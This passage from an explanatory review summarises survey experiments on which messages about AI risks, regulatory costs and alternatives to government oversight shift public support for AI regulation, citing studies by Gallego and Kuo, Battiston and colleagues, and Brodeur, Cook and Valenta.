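Trippenbach and colleagues want to motivate people who may already support regulation, because governments can ignore a view that voters hold but rarely act on. They hope that anger over everyday harms will lead to safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which could also reduce catastrophic risks. They accept that it might produce only narrow measures, such as age limits on chatbots. The survey didn't test either outcome, because it measured which messages would move people to act, not which laws they would support afterwards. Jobs could therefore be the best theme for getting people to sign a petition even if extinction were the best theme for winning support for a ban on superhuman AI.

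### Arguments about costs and alternatives

People weigh more than their worries about AI when they judge a law. In *Preferences over AI Regulation*, Gallego and Kuo tested arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulating it, and the alternatives to government regulation. They ran the study in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States between April and August 2024, and measured support for regulation in several areas, including data privacy, misinformation, security, the replacement of workers and discrimination.

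Gallego and Kuo expected each kind of argument to have a similar effect in every area. They found that all three kinds could change support in many areas and in most of the countries. This is some evidence that raising a worry affects support for rules about several harms, not just about jobs. It doesn't show which worry best predicts support for AI regulation as a whole.

Of all the messages, the arguments about alternatives to government regulation come closest to testing the distrust view. If people want government to regulate AI because they don't expect anyone else to control it, they should want this less when they hear that someone else could. These arguments can change support, which fits the distrust view. But people could also accept oversight by an independent body instead of government while still distrusting AI companies.

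In most areas, mentioning the costs of regulation lowered support more than the other arguments changed it. This may be partly because support for AI regulation is usually high. If 80% of people support a rule, a message about risk can raise support by at most 20 points, while a message about costs could in principle lower it by 80. Many people have also already heard about the risks but may not have considered what regulation would cost.

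However, support doesn't necessarily fall more than it rises just because it has more room to fall. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, most people who read nothing wanted intervention, yet the optimistic statement lowered support by less than the pessimistic one raised it. The optimistic statement praised the technology and promised to promote it, which is different from arguing that regulation is expensive. Someone can expect AI to create jobs and still want rules for it, but hearing that a rule would raise prices or delay new medicines is more likely to change their mind about that rule.

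Reassurance about a specific harm can also reduce support. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive message made people more optimistic about AI's environmental effect, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI-enabled technology. The negative message raised support for regulation. Environmental harm is neither one of the most common worries about AI nor an obvious route to extinction, so a message about a worry can change people's views on regulation even if that worry isn't their main reason for wanting it.
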